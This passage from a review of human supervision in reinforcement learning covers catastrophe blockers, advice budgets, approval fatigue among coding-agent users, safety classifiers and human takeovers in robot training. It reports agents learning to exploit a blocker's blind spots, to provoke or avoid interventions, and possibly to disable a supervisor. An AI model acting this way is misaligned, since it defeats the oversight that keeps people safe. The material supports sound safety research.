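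Neither the lander nor the drone had a way to disable its supervisor, so these studies don't show whether a larger policy gradient agent would learn to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. In the off-switch task, this would mean removing the button, though the agent could still learn to stay out of the corridor.

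## How much human time supervision takes, and how to reduce it

Agents that learn video games from the screen often need millions of steps, and a person can sit and watch only a small part of them. A program can check the agent's actions for as long as training lasts. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues had people supervise the first few hours of training and had a blocker supervise the rest. They then used their records to estimate how much human time the same approach would take in harder tasks.

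### Four and a half hours of Atari

Two of the researchers acted as the supervisor. For about 4.5 hours they watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions, while a program stored each state and proposed action and whether the supervisor had blocked it. They then paused the game and trained the blocker, an image-recognition network, to reproduce these decisions. When the game resumed, the blocker replaced the supervisor and the agent trained at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

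In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. This can happen at the start of a game, as can the catastrophes in the other two games, so the person supervising soon saw examples. Saunders and colleagues estimate that the human labour would have grown by orders of magnitude if the danger had first appeared on Road Runner's second level.

The agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes under blocking and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell 50-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 per million frames.

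The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including a Q-learning agent and one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and the agents could still master the game. When the danger is this simple, a few hours of one person's time can protect many agents.

### Why the blocker has to stay

A blocker would take less human time if the agent eventually needed no supervision. But in Pong, the trained agent still proposed entering the forbidden zone about once in 100 episodes, even though it was penalized each time. Saunders and colleagues suspected that it was forgetting what it had learned. Another possible explanation is that the agent samples its actions from its policy, so it might have drawn a bad one by chance.

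To find out which it was, they switched off the random choice, the learning, or both, and counted the attempts:

| Agent | Attempts per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Still learning, draws its actions at random | 12 |
| Still learning, always takes its most probable action | 79 |
| No longer learning, draws its actions at random | 3 |
| No longer learning, always takes its most probable action | 0 |

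Removing the randomness from the agent's choices didn't help while it was still learning, but stopping the learning did, which suggests that the agent was forgetting what it had learned. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, which is further evidence of forgetting. Forgetting is why agents that received only penalties kept returning to catastrophic actions.

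### A gap in the Road Runner blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level instead of moving on to the unfamiliar second level. A blocker that recognised every way of dying would prevent this.

The first blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained for the full experiment worked well for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The blocker's training data probably contained few images like this, and it failed to prevent the agent's deaths. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent and averaged 0.002 per frame over the whole run.

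The researchers then went through the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, retrained the blocker, and got the rate of 0.0001. The corrections added about 7 per cent to the human time and cut deaths by a factor of 20. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a supervisor should spend some time checking old decisions before collecting new ones.

The failure also shows why a blocker's accuracy on stored examples can be misleading. The agent keeps trying new behaviour, and if one of the blocker's errors leads to more reward, the agent learns to repeat the behaviour that triggers it. An error too rare to appear in a test can therefore become common during training.

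### A formula for human time

The person's time depends on three numbers. Let t be the average time needed to judge one observation, ρ the number of observations for each catastrophic proposal, and N the number of catastrophic proposals that the blocker needs as examples. The total time is

C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Both ρ and N were unusually small, ρ because an untrained agent often enters the forbidden zone, and N because the zone was so simple that 120 examples were enough.

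After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was this careful from the start would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as a lower limit for a person, collecting them would have taken two weeks of continuous watching.

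**Training a blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer.** Pre-training an agent to behave well, or using an algorithm that learns from fewer mistakes, makes catastrophic proposals rarer, so the person must watch for longer to collect each example. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an agent that explores aggressively, or one that has learned in a simulator to seek out catastrophes. This is less risky than it sounds, because the person has to stop 120 catastrophic proposals in either case, and a reckless agent only makes fewer harmless ones in between. But the reckless agent must still reach the kinds of danger that the later agent will meet.

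Supervision takes longer when the agent is slow to reach some dangers. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a building full of ledges. If walking off a ledge counted as a catastrophe, an agent in 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge, and a person would have needed at least a year to watch them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method, as it stood then, would not scale to such games. They proposed blockers that learn from fewer examples, and labels in which the person also explains why an action was dangerous.

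### The arithmetic of misses

A blocker checks far more actions than the person who trained it, so even a low error rate can produce many errors. Suppose an agent trains for 100 million steps and proposes a catastrophic action once every 100,000 steps, as the practised Pong agent did. The blocker then has to catch 1,000 catastrophic actions. If it misses 1 per cent of them, 10 get through.

If an agent attempts 1,000 catastrophic actions during a run, a miss rate of 0.1 per cent would let one through on average, and the chance of avoiding any catastrophe would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require a miss rate of about 0.005 per cent.

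Showing that a blocker is this reliable takes many tests. A blocker with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent would pass n independent tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. So for a designer to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent, the blocker must catch about 3,000 test catastrophes without a single miss. For a limit of 0.005 per cent, the number is almost 60,000.

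At the rates in the Pong experiment, a person would need about 110 hours to find and label 3,000 catastrophic proposals by a beginner agent. With a practised agent, this would take more than seven years. Designers therefore have to generate test cases deliberately, for example with an agent rewarded for causing catastrophes. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those the blocker will face later. In Road Runner, the agent learned to produce the situations that the blocker got wrong, so a test on earlier data would have underestimated the miss rate.

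False alarms also add up. If one proposed action in 100,000 is catastrophic, a blocker that wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms for every catastrophic action. This does little harm if the agent can do something else, but it would overwhelm a person who had to review every blocked action.

### Spending a fixed budget of advice

Research on advice budgets treats the number of messages as fixed and looks for the best moments to send them. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent teach a beginner. The teacher could tell the student which action to take, but only a limited number of times. They compared four rules:

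| Rule | When the teacher gives advice |
|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first states the student meets, until the budget runs out |
| Importance advising | Only in states where the choice matters enough |
| Mistake correcting | In important states, when the student announces a wrong action |
| Predictive advising | In important states, when the teacher predicts a wrong action |

They measured the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

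I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the teacher's estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. Suppose the table robot is in the open, 20 steps from docking, and discounts rewards by one per cent per step. Going forward gives a return of 81.8. A needless turn adds two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, and lowers the return to 80.2, so the importance is only 1.6. If the robot faces the edge and would dock 20 steps after turning the right way, the importance is 81.8 − (−50), or about 132. With a threshold of 10, the teacher would give advice at the edge but not in the open.

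Torrey and Taylor tested the rules in Pac-Man and in Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. The student's mistakes were hard to predict because its behaviour kept changing. In Mountain Car, which has three actions, the teacher could expect to predict the student's action correctly only about half the time.

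In the loop that Saunders and colleagues used, the supervisor sees every proposed action, so mistake correcting is always possible without predicting what the agent will do. Mistake correcting reduces the number of messages the supervisor sends but not the time spent watching. A program could calculate the importance and call the supervisor only when it is high, but this requires good estimates of return, which usually come from an agent that has already learned the task.

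Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied how a teacher can learn when to use its advice budget instead of following a fixed rule. In their Pac-Man experiments, the choice of teacher also mattered, including how consistent its own scores were, measured as their standard deviation divided by their average. According to *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the simple rule of early advising still does very well with neural-network learners when the budget is small, because steady guidance takes the student to distant states that it would rarely reach by exploring.

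Torrey and Taylor's student agents used Q-learning and Sarsa, which can learn from an advised action as if they had happened on it while exploring. A policy gradient agent with directives built into its network can't, because its gradient is zero on every advised step. Under early advising, which gives all the advice at the start, such an agent learns nothing until the advice budget runs out. The 700 directives in the maze of Plisnier and colleagues have this problem. Spreading the same advice over more episodes lets the agent learn from the steps without advice in between.

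A fixed advice budget is suitable for teaching but not for preventing accidents, because once the advice runs out, the teacher can't intervene, however dangerous the next state is.

### Calling the person only when needed

To spend less time supervising, the person must be able to stop watching for a while. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent may spend long periods far from any danger, or in places where the blocker has already proved reliable. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the person could take a break and come back when the agent is about to enter a new room.

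On the charging table, a program could call the person whenever the robot came within 0.1 units of an edge. The rest of the table is a square with sides of 0.8 units, which covers 64 per cent of the area, so the person would be free about two-thirds of the time if the robot spent equal time in every part of the table. Because the robot has no momentum, it could also stop and wait for the person.

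This is easy only because the designer knows where the danger is. If the dangers are unknown, the program can ask for help in unfamiliar states instead. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019), agents used random network distillation to measure how familiar a state was. Each agent trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, which has random, fixed weights. The imitation is good in states the agent has often visited and poor in new ones, so the agent asks for advice when the error is large. Agents in a grid world advised one another this way with some success.

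For safety, the program that decides when to call a person must not miss any new kind of catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues require it either to block a catastrophic action or to make sure that a person is watching. In tasks that can wait, the program can block any action that seems to lead somewhere new and send it to a person to judge later, so the person doesn't have to be ready at all times.

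*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also lists reasons to call a person besides unfamiliarity: the robot is about to make an irreversible contact, different measures of success disagree, or someone proposes a change to a safety component. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a trained overseer for coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. The overseer checks each action before it runs and can suspend the agent until a person answers a question. For robots, *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a learned module that takes over some of the person's interventions.

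### Proofs about asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that an agent can avoid catastrophes while asking for help less and less often, but only under certain conditions. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what to do in the current situation. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all T steps. The aim is to bring this chance as close to the mentor's as possible while the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero.

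Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose share of steps spent asking a mentor for help falls to zero can face a case where catastrophe is almost certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, a single number between 0 and 1 might describe each situation, with that range divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the answer for one section doesn't help with the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten. Half its guesses are wrong, which makes about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^−11.25, or about 1 in 77,000.

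The positive result rules such cases out with two assumptions. The first is local generalisation, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. The sections in the counterexample violate this, because each can have its own answer.

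The agent gives every candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of candidates that would have answered differently, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor has recommended the action it is about to take in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks, so any mistake it makes can only be small. For example, if the table robot is about to go forward near an edge, and the mentor has only ever answered "forward" in the middle of the table, the robot asks.

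A useful agent must collect reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the proof to tasks in which actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. The agent can lose reward relative to the mentor by reaching worse states or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches, and the guarantee against catastrophe limits both losses. If that guarantee allows a total extra risk of R over T steps, the agent loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward. R shrinks as T grows, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

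The number of questions, however, falls very slowly when the description of a state is complex. If n numbers describe the state, the limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, 100 million steps give the following shares:

| Numbers describing the state | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3, as for the table robot | 10% |
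| 10 | 43% |
| 100 | 91% |

With 10 numbers, the agent would need about four million times as many steps to halve the share. These are upper limits, so an agent may need fewer questions in practice. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar situations are, which would itself solve the open problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs, and part of the calculation is very slow. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, so that the agent doesn't need to cover every region by asking.

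The agent in these proofs learns only from the mentor's answers and never uses rewards, so it differs greatly from a policy gradient agent. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have about the same chance. The mentor's policy is fixed in the proofs, so the mentor's answers do not get worse over time.

### Attention when nearly every request is harmless

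In the Pong experiment, the supervisor let through 165 of every 166 proposed actions, or 99.4 per cent. With a practised agent, the figure would have been 99.999 per cent. Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file, so the user does much the same job as the supervisor of a reinforcement learning agent. The use of these coding agents now provides evidence of how approving almost everything affects people's attention.

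Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of permission requests. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the figure as 97 per cent. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, which may mean that they read plans more carefully, but people can also reject a plan as a matter of taste.

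A more direct test involved 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers also had little to lose in the test environment, and might have been more careful with their own files. Even so, a supervisor who misses most dangers cannot prevent accidents or provide useful labels for a blocker.

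Attention can also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to open-source software. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient.

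The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they can't establish the cause. They consider habit the more likely explanation because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back their comments most.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, an action was approved automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research on permissions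 that asking people for approval doesn't ensure that they understand the request or consider its consequences.

### Fewer requests and better ones

When a reviewer's attention is limited, sending them every action can be less safe than sending only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows this in a simulation where the reviewer becomes less reliable as requests pile up. If the program sends too few actions for review, it lets dangerous ones through itself, but if it sends too many, the tired reviewer approves them, so the safest setting is in between. This result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, so the simulation can't show where the best setting is for real people.

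Anthropic's solution is to let a classifier make most decisions. Since August 2026, the classifier has replaced permission requests by default on several of the company's plans. In Anthropic's own test, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0 per cent), and its performance didn't decline over a session. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so also requiring their approval for everything it let through would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6 per cent.

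The original version of this classifier is a language model that follows written rules, so unlike the Atari blocker, it doesn't need people to label hundreds of catastrophes to train it. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system calls in the user.

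The classifier still faces a trade-off between misses and false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless commands and missed 6.6 per cent of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. A slower second check of the flagged commands cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic says the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

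The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The set is small because each example requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice. Written rules remove the need for training examples, but a reliable estimate of the miss rate still requires many of these rare attempts.

When a person does have to decide, the request should describe what the action will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks, making quick approval deliberately harder, and having people regularly work without AI to keep their skills. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. A designer can also measure attention directly by planting harmless requests that look dangerous, as in the test with paid testers, and shorten a reviewer's shift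 when they start to catch a smaller share of them.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that people can take control less often while total oversight increases, because they spend more time on demonstrations, labels, audits and maintaining the automatic checks. A falling intervention rate therefore doesn't prove that a scheme saves labour. To find out, designers should count those hours too.

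## Human takeovers in training real robots

People who train physical robots usually watch the robot attempt a task, take the controls when it stalls or is about to break something, and hand them back once it is on course again. They rarely approve actions one at a time. Much of this research uses a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the person pushes and twists to steer the robot's hand. In a typical setup, described in *ReF-HIL* (2026), training starts from 20 successful human demonstrations, and the robot then practises on its own while a person corrects it. Current methods differ mainly in what they assume a takeover means.

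### Why robot trainers use off-policy learners

Most of these systems use an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, which can store the person's actions as ordinary data. After a step from state s to state s′, with executed action a and reward r, the critic moves its estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) → r + γ Q(s′, a′), where the agent's current policy draws a′

The formula contains no probability for a, so the mismatch that invalidates a policy gradient record doesn't arise.

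The critic also estimates the next state's value as if the agent will act there, even if the person is still steering. This update, called Virtual Sarsa, gives the agent no incentive to avoid or provoke takeovers unless they affect its reward.

The critic has to estimate the value of actions with no recorded outcome, and the actor favours the actions with the highest estimates, including those that are too high. An agent practising alone soon tries an overrated action, and the poor result enters its data. If a person takes over every time, the data never include that result and the overestimate can persist.

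### HIL-SERL step by step

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present HIL-SERL, which later studies commonly use as their point of comparison. Training a new task takes six steps:

1. The operator sets up cameras, preferably on the robot's wrist, and crops the images to the area that matters.
2. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples then supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
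3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the program stores them in a demonstration buffer.
4. The robot practises, and the operator takes over when necessary. The program stores the operator's steps both in the demonstration buffer and in a second buffer, which also holds the robot's own steps.
5. Meanwhile, the learning program draws half of each training batch from each buffer and regularly sends the robot an updated policy.
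6. As the robot improves, the operator takes over less often and for shorter periods.

Half of every batch is drawn from the demonstration buffer, which holds only human-controlled steps, and the other half from a second buffer. The human-controlled share of a batch is therefore at least 50 per cent, even when the robot has been working alone for an hour. If takeovers also make up a tenth of the second buffer, the share is 55 per cent.

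Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly using long takeovers to finish the task, because this makes the critic overestimate values, especially early in training. A likely reason is that an untrained critic can't distinguish the operator's actions from the robot's in the same position, so it assigns high values to the robot's actions even where only the operator could succeed. In their experiments, they began with long takeovers and shortened them as the robot improved.

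In tasks that involve contact, both the operator and a low-level controller protect the robot. The controller limits the robot's movements so that it can safely explore with random actions.

For most tasks, Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, an imitation method in which the robot learns only to copy the person's demonstrations and corrections. Both methods had the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Each success rate below comes from 100 attempts without human help:

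| Task | Training time (hours) | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 100% | 79% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 100% | 95% |
| Inserting a memory module | 1.5 | 100% | 29% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 100% | 41% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 100% | 26% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 100% | 79% |
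| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 100% | 2% |

A perfect score in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the policy trained by imitation. Discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas imitation learning doesn't reward a policy for working faster than the human it copies.

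Corrections made a large difference in some tasks. Without corrections, the same learning algorithm, given 200 demonstrations, inserted the memory module in 48 per cent of attempts and never assembled the dashboard, but it flipped an object in a pan every time. Luo and colleagues considered takeovers unsuitable for fast movements such as this flip and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. HIL-SERL's perfect scores on those two tasks are therefore evidence for the value of demonstrations and practice rather than takeovers.

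The researchers didn't test the robots in unstructured surroundings or vary the starting conditions much, and they are unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks.

Intervention rates are hard to convert into working time, but *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many minutes a person spent at the controls. A simulated robot learned to fit windows into openings with 2 millimetres of clearance on each side. In two experiments, each with three hours of training, an installer controlled the robot for 12 and 15 minutes, or 7 to 8 per cent of the time, not counting time spent watching. After training, the robot seated every window by itself.

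### Learning from the takeover alone

A robot can also learn from takeovers without any task reward. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. They argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, if a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns only to brake at the last moment, while a car that tries to avoid takeovers can learn to stay out of that situation.

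On a real robot, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres after 20 minutes and succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95 per cent success rate. In simulated walking, the supervisor scored only about 20 per cent of what a good walker would. RLIF scored 103 per cent, while HG-DAgger, which copied the supervisor's poor corrections, scored 12 per cent.

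These results depend on when the supervisor steps in. The simulated supervisor usually intervened when the estimated value of its own action exceeded that of the agent's by at least a margin δ. When it intervened at random instead, RLIF's average success in a task with a robotic hand and a pen fell from 78 to 35 per cent.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far RLIF's final policy falls short of the best one:

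shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the supervisor's judgement, shortfall of the supervisor's actions) + δε / (1 − γ)

The supervisor's judgement is the policy it compares the agent with, which may be better than the policy it can carry out. The quantity ε measures how often the learned policy departs from these two policies. With δ = 0.02, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1, on a scale where a perfect return is 100. A clumsy supervisor with good judgement can therefore train a good agent, as long as each decision to intervene reflects the value of the agent's current action.

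Penalising takeovers can also teach an agent to do nothing, as with Pronovost and colleagues' lunar lander, which hovered and never landed. If the person also took over whenever the robot made no progress, the agent would be penalised for hovering.

Rewarding the person's actions can teach the agent to provoke interventions. In a preliminary experiment in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) gave human-controlled steps a reward of +1. The agent learned to behave badly all the time so that the person would stay in control. A reward of −1 for the agent's rejected actions could not balance this, because the update requires the state that follows each action, and the rejected actions were never carried out.

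They solved this by setting values directly, without rewards. During a takeover, the critic learns a value of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action the agent proposed in the same state. Neither label requires a next state. An ordinary update with a reward of zero then spreads these values to earlier steps, so with γ = 0.99, an action ten steps before one labelled +1 can receive a value of 0.90. The mistake that led to a takeover can also receive a high value, because the person's action, labelled +1, comes next.

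Peng and colleagues taught agents to drive in several simulators, including the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with a person taking over through a steering wheel, gamepad or keyboard. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) extends this work to mobile robots.

*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) applies a related proxy value method to a real vehicle. Human takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then declined. They rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the car could complete its route without a takeover. The rise shows that a low takeover rate on an easy route is weak evidence of how well the car will drive on a harder one.

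### When people step in and how well they correct

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested common assumptions about takeovers by studying real people. Eight participants with experience steering robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL's method. This produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded transitions, about 40,000 of them under human control. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and a critic to estimate the value of any state or action.

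Every participant took over when the estimated value of the robot's position had stopped rising or had fallen over several steps. The robot's actions at those moments were almost as good as usual, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

The researchers turned the finding into a model of when people intervene. It compares the current value with the value nine steps earlier and makes a takeover likely if the change is below a threshold. The threshold that best fitted the data was −0.158, so the fitted model reacts to a clear loss of progress more than to a simple pause. They then compared its predictions with those of two other models, using data they had set aside:

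| Model of when people take over | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the average human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress predicts takeovers best, but more than four in five of the model's alarms are false. People evidently also respond to things the model leaves out, and they differ from one another.

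People's corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the estimated time to reach the goal after each action by the estimated time after the best action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations, where 1 is ideal. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

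The ratio probably exaggerates how bad the corrections were. A wasted move that the robot has to undo adds two steps, which gives a ratio of 1.1 if the goal is 20 steps away but 3 if it is one step away. The average may therefore depend heavily on corrections near the goal. The critic may also underestimate the value of positions that the reference policy seldom visited. The difference between corrections and demonstrations is more informative than either number, since both come from the same critic.

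People also often used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Either grasp can succeed, but a robot that copies the person's movements too closely may mix incompatible plans.

### A bonus for corrected steps

Q-OIL, a method by Teegavarapu and colleagues, uses human corrections as suggestions about where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the value of human-controlled steps and a weak incentive to imitate them. The robot still learns from the task reward whether the suggestion was useful.

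An ordinary critic would pass this bonus back to earlier steps. Suppose the bonus is 0.025 per step, the discount is one per cent per step and a takeover lasts 20 steps. The mistake that caused the takeover could then gain up to 0.45 in value, while completing the task 50 steps later is worth only 0.61. The robot would have a strong incentive to get stuck again. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

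Q_task(s, a) → r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) → r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The bonus b applies only to human-controlled steps. The robot chooses its actions with the optimistic critic, Q_opt, but both critics use Q_task to estimate the value of later steps, so the bonus does not raise the value of the step before a takeover. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus increased.

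Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades on its own because takeovers make up a shrinking share of the stored data. But it can't fade far in a short run. If people controlled 1,500 of 10,000 steps, those steps are still 15 per cent of the data at the end.

Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 training runs. Q-OIL learned best, while HIL-SERL's method and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. The methods were also tested on a real robot that had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates there were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort. One person supervised all the real-robot training, and most tests had only 10 to 20 attempts.

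The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The comparison method combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections but had no bonus:

| Two-armed task | Success, Q-OIL | Success, no bonus | Steps under human control, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, no bonus |
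|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The backpack result, from 30 attempts, is too large to be explained by chance in the tests. The coffee task was tested with ten attempts per method, and two equally good policies would show at least as large a difference about 18 per cent of the time.

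### What this means for simulated supervisors

Researchers often replace the human supervisor with a program because real training sessions are slow. To measure how much this affects the results, Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the six methods by their final success, first with real people and then with each of three models of when people intervene. Only the progress model produced the same ranking as real people. HIL-SERL's method looked better when takeovers were random, and HG-DAgger looked better when the simulated person reacted to the value of individual actions.

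RLIF's simulations and its mathematical limit both assume a supervisor who reacts to single actions, so neither is strong evidence of how RLIF performs with people. The peg and cloth experiments don't have this problem, because a real person supervised them. The ranking of the six methods comes from only four people and two tasks, so the progress model also needs testing with other people and tasks.

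When the simulated supervisor always corrected the robot perfectly, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. As the corrections got worse, Q-OIL's lead grew. A simulation with a perfect supervisor can therefore make methods that copy corrections look more useful than they would be with real people.

### Treating a takeover as a preference

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a comparison, in which the person preferred one action to another in the same state. The person's action doesn't have to be ideal, only better than the robot's. The robot also learns from the task reward, and after each takeover it minimises an additional loss:

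β(s) × (‖ã − a_p‖ − ‖ã − a_w‖)

Here ã is the action that the robot would now choose, a_p is the person's action and a_w is the rejected one. Reducing this loss moves the robot towards the person's choice and away from its old one. The gate β(s) controls how much this matters in each state. For states with takeovers, the target for the gate is

σ(Q(s, a_p) − Q(s, ã))

where σ is the sigmoid function. If the critic rates the two actions equally, the target is 0.5. Success earns a reward of 1, so the difference in value usually lies between −1 and 1 and the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. The person's preference therefore keeps some influence even when the critic favours the robot's action. In states without takeovers, training pushes the gate towards zero.

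One task was to press a bell from above. A robot trained without the preferences tended to move sideways close to the bell, which could tip it over. Only the person's corrections distinguished this approach from pressing straight down, because the success reward was the same for both.

| Task | OHP-RL | HIL-SERL | SiLRI, which imitates corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 98% | 100% |
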